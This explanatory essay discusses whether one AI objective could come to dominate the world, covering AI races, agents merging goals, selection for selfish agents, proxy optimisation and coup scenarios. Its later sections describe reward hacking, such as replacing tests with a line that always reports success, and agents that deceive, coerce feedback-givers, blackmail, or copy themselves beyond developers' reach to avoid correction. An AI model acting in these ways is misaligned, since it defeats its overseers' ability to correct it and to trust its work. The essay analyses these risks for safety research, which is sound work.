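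None of these obstacles is certain to work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that AI might keep finding more efficient ways to train its successors, even if the returns to data and computing power diminish. The leader's AI might also improve the leader's security, making theft and sabotage harder just when rivals most needed them.

### How long developers stay ahead

Recent leads in AI capability have been short. The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's original GPT-4, released in March 2023, led the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Since early 2024, the top place has changed hands 17 times and the median leader has held it for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The longest lead since GPT-4's was just over three months, held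 by OpenAI's o1.

These totals count models, so they rise when a company replaces its own leading model, even if no rival has caught up. But companies have also overtaken each other. In Epoch's scores, Google passed OpenAI in November 2025, fell behind in December, went ahead again in February 2026 and fell behind again in March. The margins in the last three changes were about a point or less, and the scores are uncertain by several points, so it is often impossible to tell which company was ahead.

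Open-weight models matter most for Schmidhuber's prediction because they let many users choose an AI's goal. On Epoch AI's index, they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months and 8 points between January 2026 and late spring, up from three months and about 7 points in Epoch's earlier measurement. The Chinese company Moonshot released its open-weight Kimi K2.6 in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, which Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier.

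The true lag may be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber capabilities, which a leader might use to disarm its rivals. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the lag by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private testers may run open models through outside hosting companies that degrade the models' performance, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

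A short lag could still become a large difference in capability if progress accelerated. Frontier scores have risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, so at a steady rate a lag of four months corresponds to

15 × 4/12 = 5 points.

At the current rate of 15 points a year, a four-month lag corresponds to 5 points. The measured gap is 8 points, probably because scores rise in jumps when companies release new models. If AI research became ten times faster, scores would rise by 150 points a year, and followers who were still four months behind would trail by 50 points. That is about twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, or two generations of models.

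This calculation assumes that followers stay four months behind. If every step in catching up also became ten times faster, the lag would shrink to about 12 days and the gap would stay at 5 points. Distillation and software experiments might well speed up along with the rest of AI research, but data centre construction probably would not, because it requires physical work such as pouring concrete and installing electrical transformers and power lines.

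Epoch's figures also come from a period when leading companies generally sold access to their best models. A developer that expected a decisive advantage could keep its best model to itself, which would prevent rivals from distilling it and hide the size of the lead. The short leads of recent years are therefore good evidence that no company has yet pulled far ahead, but weaker evidence about what would happen once AI did most of the research.

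### Bargaining towards a shared goal

One goal could also come to dominate without one AI defeating the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, has argued that powerful AIs with different goals might cooperate so closely that they would act as a single agent. In the ideal case, the AIs would read one another's code, negotiate, and adopt a single utility function under which each expects to do at least as well as it would in a conflict.

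Suppose the agent that wants to preserve a forest and the agent that wants to clear it for farmland dispute 100 hectares. A fight would ruin 20 hectares, and each agent has an even chance of winning the other 80, so each can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40 hectares. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives each of them more than 40. They might agree that from now on they will both maximise

*wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂,

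where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are their original utility functions and the weight *w* reflects their bargaining power. If their utility functions have the same shape, and each values an extra hectare less the more it already has, equal weights lead to an equal division. If one agent had a 70 per cent chance of winning the fight, it would expect 56 hectares from fighting and could hold out for more than that.

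After the merger, both agents would make the same choices in the same situation. Their goals would no longer differ, although the shared goal would include something of each original. Anyone outside the agreement would face a single objective backed by both agents' resources.

A merger requires each agent to know the other's actual goal and to be sure that the other can't back out. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might enable countries to make binding commitments, and programs that can read one another's code might do this better than people do. But today's models have no utility function written in their code. Mazeika's team estimated utility functions from models' answers, but the estimates failed to predict many of the models' other choices. An agent might also show its partner one program and run another. And before the merger, each agent would have a reason to misrepresent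 its goal, as a negotiator has a reason to seem harder to satisfy than he is.

Agents can also avoid fighting without merging. The two forest agents could sign a contract for 50 hectares each and keep their own goals for the next dispute. Merging would save them from having to negotiate every dispute and check that the other has kept its word, so it becomes more attractive the more often they deal with each other. Merging therefore seems plausible for a few very capable systems that have explicit goals and interact constantly, but much less so for the millions of agents that companies are likely to deploy.

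### One supplier's model nearly everywhere

A company could spread one set of values by selling a good product. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines a laboratory, OpenMind, that discovers a simple algorithm able to learn any task at least as well as a person. OpenMind sells it to companies and governments at a reasonable price, so they have little reason to develop their own, and OpenMind comes to dominate AI as Google has dominated search. Its researchers' intentions then shape most or all human-level agents. Hendrycks calls this story optimistic, because the researchers are trustworthy and resist the temptations of power, and he considers it highly improbable.

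The scenario requires that rivals cannot copy the discovery, that the price is low enough to discourage them from trying, and that customers do not change the model's trained values. The short leads on Epoch's index and the division of business spending among several suppliers are evidence against the first condition.

Hendrycks's account of web browsers shows how a supplier can lose a very strong position. Microsoft required people to use Internet Explorer for certain websites and prevented them from removing it, but Google's Chrome still displaced it. Microsoft then built its next browser, Edge, on the same underlying technology as Chrome. Competition therefore also led the two rivals to the same design, and AI developers who imitate one another's successes might converge in the same way.

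Even under a complete monopoly, agents' goals would differ wherever customers gave conflicting instructions, as when copies of one model negotiate rents for both landlords and tenants. The supplier's objective would dominate only if training led the model to put it above what customers asked for. In a mild case, a shopping agent would favour its maker's products whenever it could do so without being caught. In a more serious case, every copy would have an aim that no customer had noticed, and all of them would act on it in the same circumstances. This could not be detected from market shares, because customers would still appear to be using their agents for thousands of different purposes.

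### Goals that spread better than others

The later stage of Schmidhuber's prediction could come about through natural selection, without a conqueror, agreement or monopoly, because selection can favour some goals over others even if nobody intends it to. Hendrycks applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later generations resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI agents appear to meet all three. They differ in goals and abilities, developers base new agents on old ones or imitate successful rivals, and customers use some agents more than others.

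In one of Hendrycks's examples, some companies tell their agents not to break the law, while others tell theirs not to get caught breaking it. The second group of agents may break the law only rarely, but they have every option the law-abiding agents have and some extra ones, so they will tend to do better, and other companies will copy them.

Selection can work quickly even when the advantage is small. Suppose 1 per cent of agents have a goal that makes them spread 10 per cent faster than the others in each generation. The ratio of these agents to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each time, so after *n* generations it is

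1.1ⁿ/99.

After 97 generations, these agents make up more than 99 per cent of the population. This takes nearly a century if a generation lasts a year, but less than two years if developers replace their agents every week. Hendrycks expects generations of AI to become far shorter than that once AIs design their own successors.

The example assumes that the advantage never changes, but it may depend on what other agents are doing. Goals that suit different kinds of work can coexist, and an agent that is good at exploiting another type does best while that type is common. Hendrycks himself argues that varied groups of agents adapt better to change, are less likely to fail all at once and benefit from specialisation. If he is right, selection would preserve some of this variety.

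A goal also spreads only if developers copy it along with whatever makes an agent successful. A company that imitates a rival's agent may copy its abilities but train in the company's own values, so the rival's goal would not spread. People still do most of the selecting, by deciding which agents to buy, retrain or switch off. This should favour agents that please their users, although Hendrycks warns that agents which only appear useful may spread as well. He expects people to lose this control as competition leads them to delegate more decisions, including those about the next generation of AI.

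Hendrycks's main prediction is that selection will favour selfish agents, by which he means agents that spread their own traits at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Deceiving people, gaining power and avoiding shutdown could all help an agent do this. Such agents would be alike but would not share a goal, just as rival firms each try to maximise their own profit. Selection would produce a dominant objective only if one lineage of agents eliminated all the others and its members then stopped competing with each other.

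### Whether a dominant system would hold together

Members of a successful species can be one another's worst rivals. Hendrycks describes how male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males. An AI that had defeated every outside rival might face similar conflict among its own parts.

Some people argue that any sufficiently complex system, whether a person, a society or an AI, will have too many internal conflicts to pursue one goal consistently. For example, the part of a powerful AI that specialises in designing chips might keep claiming most of the system's resources long after better chips had stopped being useful, and the other parts might be unable to overrule it. If they could, each part would have a reason to seize control of how the system divides its resources.

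This argument gives some reason to doubt that the first very capable AI would succeed at anything as complicated as taking over the world, but it does little to show that no AI ever could. People and organisations have many internal conflicts, yet much of the time they act as if they had a single goal. Some human inconsistency probably exists because other people punish certain wishes, so it can be useful to suppress a wish and act on it only when nobody is looking. An AI trained for one objective might have much less need to suppress wishes in this way. If many developers keep building such systems, the risk remains even if only one of them produces an AI that consistently pursues a single goal.

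Copying creates a separate problem. Suppose a dominant AI runs as 1,000 copies, and each has an independent 0.1 per cent chance per year of acquiring a different goal through further training or a fault. The chance that at least one copy does so within a year is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

A single altered copy is dangerous to the system only if it can hide or win over other copies. Unlike a species or an empire, a software system can compare its copies exactly and restore any that have changed. But copies have to change in order to learn, so the system would have to allow learning while detecting any that altered the copies' goals. Human developers face a version of this problem with their own models.

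If the dominant power were a state that controlled its AI, whether it kept pursuing one goal would depend on its politics. Amadori and colleagues note that it isn't clear whether the winner of an AI race could remain internally stable. Its government could split, fall to a coup or lose an election. The state might remain supreme for a century while its objective changed every few years, in which case no single goal would have dominated for long.

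### Whether states would agree to hold back

People who think a race to superintelligence is unavoidable often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with a payoff of 4 to a state that races alone, 3 to each state if neither races, 2 to each if both race, and 0 to a state that holds back while the other races. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3.

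Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, question whether these are the right payoffs. They model two states that each choose either to race or to pause for safety. Winning safely is worth 1, and losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner raced, its superintelligence has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control, which reduces both states' payoffs by *C*. *C* can be greater than 1, so a catastrophe can outweigh everything a state could gain by winning.

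If both states make the same choice, the more advanced one wins with probability

*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ represents uncertainty about the technology. Racing against a state that has paused improves a state's chances. With σ = 0.1 and two equally capable states, a state that races alone wins about 82 per cent of the time instead of 50. Suppose the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1) and a catastrophe is five times as bad as victory is good (*C* = 5). One state's expected payoffs are then as follows.

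| | The other state pauses | The other state races |
|---|---|---|
| **It pauses** | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| **It races** | 0.08 | −0.33 |

Each state's best choice is now to do whatever the other does. Both would much rather pause together than race together, but neither wants to pause alone, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. For these values of *W* and σ, matching the other state is the best choice whenever *C* is between about 1.6 and 8.9. Each state races if *C* is lower and pauses if *C* is higher, regardless of what the other does.

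Roussel and colleagues also find that, in their model, a large lead can cause the leading state to pause while its rival races. If the leader would win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, and *C* is 3, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe. The other state races because cutting corners is its only realistic chance of overtaking.

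The results are sensitive to the values chosen for the model. When σ is doubled to 0.2, the level of *C* at which equal states pause unconditionally falls from 8.9 to 2.2. The 15 per cent risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent of whom saw at least a 10 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. The model also uses the 15 per cent figure for how much speed a state gains by racing, although a reckless method might be very dangerous and hardly any faster. It treats each state as a single decision-maker and assumes that both consider a catastrophe equally bad. The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven contributors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

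States will act on the cost they perceive, which Roussel and colleagues argue is rising. They cite warnings from researchers, a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and government measures such as President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also judge, however, that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the United States and China may still have a chance to build the trust that the middle range of the model requires.

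The model refutes the claim that competition forces self-interested states to race whatever the risks. It doesn't show that states would keep an agreement to pause, which would depend on being able to detect cheating. In the equations, one of the two states always wins the race, and when both pause, the winner gets there safely. If that victory brought a decisive strategic advantage, even a successful moratorium would end with one state able to impose its goals on everyone else.

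A treaty between two governments would also do little about selection among the agents that companies already use. Hendrycks thinks "unprecedented global and economic coordination" could prevent the competition that drives selection, but this would mean restraining firms everywhere as well as states. An authority able to do that reliably would be close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

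## The danger of optimising a single measure

People rarely give an agent exactly what they want as its goal. They give it a proxy, a measurable stand-in such as exam results for learning or clicks for interest, and the agent may then raise the proxy in ways that harm whatever it leaves out. This is the most developed argument that a single dominant objective is dangerous, because it explains how an objective that looked harmless, or even admirable, could do great damage. It applies both to a minor agent in one company and to an agent whose objective dominates the world, but the damage is likely to grow with the agent's reach.

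### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure becomes less reliable the more people use it as a target. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of teachers who train pupils for a particular test at the expense of understanding. Similarly, when universities count publications, scientists publish their results in fragments to raise their count.

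In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, all of which can make exam marks a worse guide to learning when people pursue high marks. Some pupils with top marks were lucky, so a college that selects by marks also selects for luck. Practice papers may help in moderation but crowd out real learning when pupils do nothing else. A teacher can raise marks without increasing understanding by drilling the likely answers. And pupils who know that their future depends on their marks have a reason to cheat.

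### The proxy theorem

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when this kind of failure is certain. In the paper's model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world, and her utility *U* rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state *s* is possible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with each attribute. Once all resources are in use, she can have more of one attribute only by having less of another. She gives an agent a proxy for *U* that rises with some of the attributes but ignores at least one.

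If the agent's work settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy includes, so its work would not have settled.

This may do no harm if the minimum is tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it does unlimited harm. Choose any level of utility *u*, however low. If an ignored attribute can fall far enough, complete optimisation of the proxy will eventually bring the person's utility down to *u* or below. This holds for every such proxy if and only if the set of states with

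*C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*

is compact for every *u*. Compact here means closed and bounded. In practical terms, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns tend to produce this situation, because trading one attribute for another may be worthwhile at first but eventually costs more than it gains.

The proof applies however the agent works, so a better algorithm would not avoid the problem. But it requires that the proxy stays fixed, the agent optimises it completely, and the ignored attribute can fall a long way. A legal or physical limit on that fall would also limit the loss.

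Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. But well-being and diversity are hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. When the proxy is at its maximum, revenue and engagement are each about 7.1 and the other two attributes are zero, so utility is about 14.1. In their simulation, utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same thing happens whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

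### A worked example

A simpler case allows a comparison of one agent with several. Suppose a town has 10 units of resources to divide between two goods, *a* and *b*, and its welfare is ln(*a*) + ln(*b*). The logarithm gives diminishing returns, so going from 1 unit of a good to 2 adds as much welfare as going from 5 to 10. The town tells an agent to maximise *a*, which is scarce at the start.

| *a* | *b* | Welfare |
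|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Anyone who tested the agent while *a* rose from 1 to 5 would see the proxy and the town's welfare improve together. Above 5, the proxy keeps improving but welfare falls, and it falls without limit as *a* approaches 10.

Now suppose the town has two agents with 5 units each, one maximising *a* and the other *b*. Each spends everything on its own good, and welfare is 3.22, the highest possible, although neither agent has welfare as its goal. This result depends on the equal division of resources. If the agent for *a* had 9 units and the agent for *b* had 1, welfare would be only 2.20.

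The two agents no longer succeed when welfare also depends on a third good, *c*, such as clean air. Welfare is now ln(*a*) + ln(*b*) + ln(*c*), which reaches its maximum of 3.61 when the 10 units are divided equally among the three goods. But the two agents still control all the resources and spend nothing on *c*. When *c* is down to 0.01 and they split the rest equally between *a* and *b*, welfare is −1.39, and it falls without limit as *c* approaches zero.

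A third agent that maximises *c* can prevent this even with fairly few resources. If *c* gets 1 unit and each of the others gets 4.5, welfare is 3.01. But the other two agents would each gain by taking that unit, so the third agent must also be able to keep it. Goal diversity therefore protects welfare only if an agent with secure resources pursues each thing people value. Markets may not supply such an agent for clean air, because people who buy agents mostly pay for benefits they can keep for themselves.

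The theorem does not prove that single objectives are harmful in themselves. In the example, one agent that maximised ln(*a*) + ln(*b*) + ln(*c*) would reach 3.61, more than the three advocates reach with unequal budgets. The collapse happens because the objective leaves something out. A single dominant objective makes such an omission more dangerous because no other agent can defend what is left out, but a complete objective would not cause this kind of harm.

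### Rewarding the means

A proxy can also go wrong by including something it should not. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses agents whose proxy gives some reward for an instrumental goal, so they may pursue the means as if it were the end.

Suppose a proxy gives an agent 100 points for completing a project, after which the agent must spend 1,000 steps on routine work before it can complete another. The agent averages just under 0.1 points a step. If the proxy also gives 5 points for every step the agent spends holding the project's funds, the agent scores about fifty times higher by holding them and never starting the project, which achieves nothing its principal wanted. In this example, the mistake becomes serious once the proxy gives more than about 0.1 points a step for holding the funds, a thousandth of the reward for completing the project.

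The result depends on the long wait between projects. If the agent could complete one every ten steps, it would average 10 points a step and have no reason to leave the money unspent. Still, a person who rates an agent's work step by step could easily make the mistake of approving of fundraising because it looks like progress.

### Whether one number can serve as a goal

Researchers disagree about whether a single number could serve as an objective that leaves nothing out. In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called the reward at each step and learns to make the total as large as possible. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) started the dispute by suggesting in *Reward is enough* that pursuing such a reward in a rich enough environment could produce every ability people associate with intelligence. For example, a squirrel that tries to minimise its hunger needs perception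 to find nuts, memory to recall where it hid them, and social skill to mislead thieves.

Silver and colleagues' best example is AlphaZero, a program that received a reward only at the end of a game of Go, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It still discovered new openings and learned to play safely when ahead, skills for which earlier researchers had written separate objectives. Silver and colleagues add that one number can combine several objectives by giving each a weight.

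The hypothesis concerns an agent's abilities and does not imply that maximising a reward would be safe. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. They imagine an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent new technology and found a pebble-collecting corporation. In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) point out that this agent closely resembles Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that uses up the world's resources because its only goal is to make paperclips. They want agents to receive a separate score for each objective instead of a single number (a scalar).

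Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose a self-driving car can follow one of three policies. The cautious policy scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, the reckless one scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed, and the balanced one scores 4 for each. If safety has weight *w* and speed has weight 1 − *w*, the weighted totals are 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. One of the extreme policies always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects the balanced policy, even if it is the only one that passengers would accept.

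This is a good objection to weighted sums but not to single numbers in general. The product of the two scores is also a single number, and it ranks the balanced policy first, with 16 against 0 for the others. Vamplew and colleagues make a stronger point about lexicographic preferences, under which no gain in speed can make up for any loss of safety. If safety varies continuously, no single number can represent these preferences. But if safety is scored in whole points and speed runs from 0 to 10, the formula 11 × safety + speed represents them exactly.

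Their practical objections are more convincing. People disagree about ethics, their priorities change, and the engineers who set a reward rarely live with the results. Separate scores make it easier to adjust an agent. If fuel becomes expensive, a car that has learned about fuel, comfort and safety separately can give fuel more weight immediately, while a car trained on one combined score has to learn a new policy. Separate scores also let people see which trade-off led to an accident.

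Animals offer some support for this design. Evolution selects only for reproduction, but it has produced creatures with many drives, such as hunger, thirst and avoidance of pain, that operate on different timescales. Vamplew and colleagues concede that an agent with a single reward might develop similar drives, but they think it would be more practical, and easier to get right, for people to design the separate objectives.

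### Rewards that people can adjust

David Silver and Richard Sutton, who both worked on *Reward is enough*, have since proposed making the reward adjustable. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes a future in which agents learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions and only partly from human writing. A neural network would turn signals from the world into a reward that suits each user's goal. If a user asks for help with her fitness, the reward might depend on her heart rate, sleep and step count. Her later feedback would adjust the network, so a small amount of human judgement could guide a great deal of independent learning.

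Silver and Sutton believe that letting people's reactions change an agent's reward could prevent a paperclip disaster. As the paperclips piled up, people would become alarmed, and their alarm would change the reward before the agent used up the Earth. They compare this to the way people revise one another's targets when someone games the system. They don't promise perfect alignment, and they acknowledge that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

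Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, argues that the plan would fail once agents became capable enough. An agent rewarded for a user's fitness measurements could score well by forcing the user to exercise, or by attaching her step counter to a paint shaker. An agent rewarded for a user's Spanish exam result in five years could bribe the examiner. Feedback is also a measurement, so an agent that depended on it could gain by coercing the person who gives it. Byrnes concludes that letting a network choose among a hundred signals won't help if every combination rewards something dangerous.

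He accepts that developers can correct today's agents by trial and error. They run an agent, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. But a sufficiently good planner would anticipate the correction and treat it as an obstacle. It might behave well until it had copied itself somewhere its developers couldn't reach, after which further feedback would have no effect.

The disagreement is partly about timing. Silver and Sutton's method could work as long as people notice problems before the agent can prevent a correction, whereas Byrnes is describing what would happen once it can. His examples assume that the agent pursues the reward its developers wrote, but he explains that agents of this type choose plans using a learned estimate of future reward, which can differ from the reward itself. Many people avoid an addictive drug even though taking it would be intensely rewarding.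 An agent might likewise pass up a loophole in its reward, but it might also acquire a goal that nobody intended. Byrnes sees no reason to expect errors in the written reward and errors in the learned estimate to cancel out.

### Reward hacking in trained models

Agents exploit flaws in their rewards, which researchers call reward hacking or specification gaming. In a well-known case from the boat-racing game *Coast Runners*, an agent earned a high score by going round in circles with its boat on fire instead of following the course. In a more practical case, an agent rewarded for writing code that passes a set of tests can get full marks by replacing the tests with a line that always reports success. Byrnes cites a Google DeepMind paper that explores this case.

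Language models learned mostly by imitating human text until developers began to rely more on reinforcement learning. In April 2025, Byrnes reported small but increasing amounts of ruthless behaviour in models trained this way, and named OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 as examples of such training. He also referred to deceptive behaviour by o3, a later OpenAI model. This is weak evidence about reward hacking, because Byrnes mentions these cases in passing and gives no rates, and a model may mislead people for reasons other than a flawed reward.

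A reader of Byrnes's essay thought the behaviour of o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave grounds for hope, because it suggested that developers might have to solve reward hacking before they could build extremely capable AI. Commercial pressure would then produce the solution. Byrnes replied that o3's dishonesty was probably a minor fault that companies would soon correct by ordinary methods, since they can penalise flagrant lying as easily as wrong answers. He was less hopeful about more capable agents. If developers penalise only the misbehaviour they detect, they may remove the warning signs and leave the cause in place.

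Recommendation systems provide older evidence from everyday use. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite research that connects rankings optimised for engagement with clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation. These problems have other causes too, so it is hard to say how much the rankings contribute. But a system can do this sort of harm without superhuman intelligence if it optimises a narrow measure and has a large audience.

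### Whether an intelligent agent could have only one goal

Heylighen, who studies complex systems in Brussels, agrees that a narrow objective is dangerous but doubts that a superintelligence could pursue one. He starts with the number of possibilities an agent would have to consider. A chess game with about 30 legal moves at each of 60 turns can unfold in 30⁶⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁸⁸ ways. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10,000⁵⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. In the real world there is no limit to what might happen next, so no computer could evaluate every course of action to find the one with the highest utility.

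An intelligent agent therefore needs a way to ignore nearly everything. In Heylighen's view, people do this with many partly conflicting values, such as fear, curiosity and fairness, which direct their attention to what is relevant. Language models absorb similar values from human writing. A model asked to design a paperclip factory would not propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible continuation. A developer who forced a model to consider only paperclips would remove the values that guide its search, leaving it less creative and less capable. It would never even finish listing the possible obstacles to making paperclips, since rust, termites, lightning and any living person could all count as obstacles.

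The argument is right that if what people want depends on countless interacting circumstances, any utility function they write will be incomplete. But the proxy theorem assumes this incompleteness, so the argument strengthens the case that a powerful agent with a fixed objective would be dangerous.

The numbers don't support Heylighen's further conclusion that no such agent could be very capable. An objective can be easy to calculate even if the best way of achieving it is not. Counting paperclips is simple, and so is checking who has won a game of Go. AlphaZero could not examine every possible game, but it learned which moves were worth examining, and its only reward was for winning. It had to play better than its opponents, but not perfectly. An agent with the goal of making paperclips would likewise have to deal with the obstacles it met, but could ignore most others.

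Games are a favourable case, however, because AlphaZero could play millions of them in an exact simulation with clear rules. An agent in a real economy has incomplete information and can't restart after a mistake. Heylighen accepts that more computing power helps greatly with chess but expects much smaller gains with societies, markets and the weather. AlphaZero shows that a single goal and great skill can go together, but not that they would in every setting.

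The values that models learn from text give some protection, but how much survives depends on later training, because developers can reward results that human writers would never have approved of. Heylighen warns that a model might try to save its user's job by finding material to blackmail her boss. He thinks developers can prevent such obvious wrongs with guardrails, meaning training that teaches a model to refuse them, though he accepts that people can sometimes get around the guardrails. His confidence that a model would never choose monstrous means is therefore most justified for models that still mainly imitate people.

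### Whether the remedies work

Giving an agent several objectives is not enough if the list still has gaps. The proxy theorem applies even to a proxy that covers 99 of 100 valued attributes, provided the missing one can fall far enough. In the town, adding *b* to the agent's objective would protect *b* but not clean air. A longer list does leave fewer attributes unprotected, and separate scores make it easier for people to notice when one falls.

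An agent might do better if it were uncertain about its objective. Suppose it is considering an action that has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its principal and a 40 per cent chance of costing her 20. Acting without asking has an expected value of

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

If the agent asks and she knows the answer, it acts only when the result is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The agent therefore has a reason to consult her. If it thought the chance of harm was only 1 per cent, asking would raise the expected value by only 0.01 × 20 = 0.2, and it would act without asking whenever interrupting her would lower the value by more than 0.2.

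Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot that escapes into an automated factory whose AI has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. A system that recognises its uncertainty could ask a person or shut the line down, but only if it realises that the animal might matter. In the town, an agent that was unsure how to weigh *a* against *b* would ask about those two and still destroy the clean air, because it would not have considered that its objective might leave out a value.

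Another approach is to limit how far the agent optimises. Some AI safety researchers favour satisficing, which means aiming for a result that is good enough instead of the best. If the town's agent had to raise *a* from 1 to 5 and stop, welfare would reach its maximum of 3.22. If the target were 9.99, satisficing would be almost as bad as maximising, so the person who sets the target needs to know roughly when raising *a* becomes dangerous. Byrnes considers limits on time, such as rewarding an agent only for improving its user's fitness over the next hour. The agent would then have little reason to make elaborate plans against her, but it would also lose the long-term planning that people want from such agents. A company that accepted this loss might fall behind competitors whose agents still planned ahead.

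Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the problem disappears if the agent leaves everything outside its proxy unchanged. Suppose the town begins with *a* = 1, *b* = 7 and *c* = 2, a welfare of 2.64. An agent that maximises ln(*a*) + ln(*b*) while keeping *c* at 2 will settle on 4 units each of *a* and *b*. This raises welfare to 3.47, close to the maximum of 3.61, without anyone having to put a value on clean air. But the agent has to recognise that it must leave clean air alone, although nobody mentioned it. Researchers have tried to avoid this requirement by penalising any large change to the world, an approach that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain difficult.

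They also give conditions under which repeated correction works, which supports part of Silver and Sutton's proposal. At each check, the person chooses the attributes where extra resources would currently benefit her most, and the agent works on those until the next check. In the town with two goods, an extra unit of *a* is worth far more than an extra unit of *b* when *a* = 1 and *b* = 9. If people check after every unit, they can stop the agent when the two goods are equal. If they wait until it has moved 8.9 units from *b* to *a*, welfare falls from 2.20 to −0.01.

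The guarantee requires the agent to change the world slowly compared with the time people need to react. The agent must also waste nothing, so that everything it takes from an ignored attribute goes into the proxy. Otherwise, it might destroy a great deal of *b* for a tiny gain in *a*, and people could be sure of avoiding a loss only by switching it off immediately. Most importantly, the agent must not prevent people from changing its proxy. Byrnes expects very capable agents to undermine people's ability to do this, and people would also lose that ability if the agent's owner had enough power to ignore everyone else's complaints.

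## The danger of a goal that nothing can oppose

Even if engineers solved the problem of proxies, so that an agent pursued exactly the goal its principal had in mind, a world run for that goal could still go badly. The principal might want something terrible for everyone else, or might mean well but hold mistaken values that nobody could correct any longer. If the values were sound, the systems that served them might still all share a fault and fail at once.

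### Whose welfare the formula counts

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, expects researchers to solve the technical problems of designing ethical AI and thinks the greatest risks are political. In the design he prefers, an AI learns how each person values every possible outcome and maximises the average, adjusted to help the least satisfied most. But the owners of such a system could replace the average with a weighted sum,

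Σ *c*(*d*)*u*(*d*),

where *u*(*d*) is the utility of person *d* and the weights *c*(*d*) add up to 1. The weights might be proportional to people's shares in the company that owns the system. In the extreme case, one person has a weight of 1 and everybody else has a weight of 0.

An AI serving a society of 100 people might have to choose between two policies. One gives the largest shareholder a utility of 1 and everyone else 0, while the other gives everyone 0.5. If everyone's utility has equal weight, the first policy scores 0.01 and the second 0.5. If the weights are proportional to shares, the first policy wins as soon as one person owns more than half the company. The AI correctly maximizes its objective in both cases. Better knowledge of human values wouldn't help the other 99 people, because the calculation already includes their losses accurately but gives them too little weight.

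Hibbard warns that a single superintelligent system would have "absolute power over humanity", which would greatly tempt whoever ran it. He cites experiments in which socially powerful people sought less information about others and were more likely to stereotype them. These experiments are weak evidence of how a ruler of the world would behave, and Hibbard points out that some very powerful people devote their lives to helping the poorest. He also cites the many catastrophes in history that followed when a small group took control of a society. This evidence is stronger, although those groups all depended on many other people to carry out their orders.

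### Rule without helpers

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse to cooperate. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, argues that AI could remove that dependence. If AI could do all these people's jobs, a leader could replace them with systems loyal to one person. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even the allies who helped carry it out.

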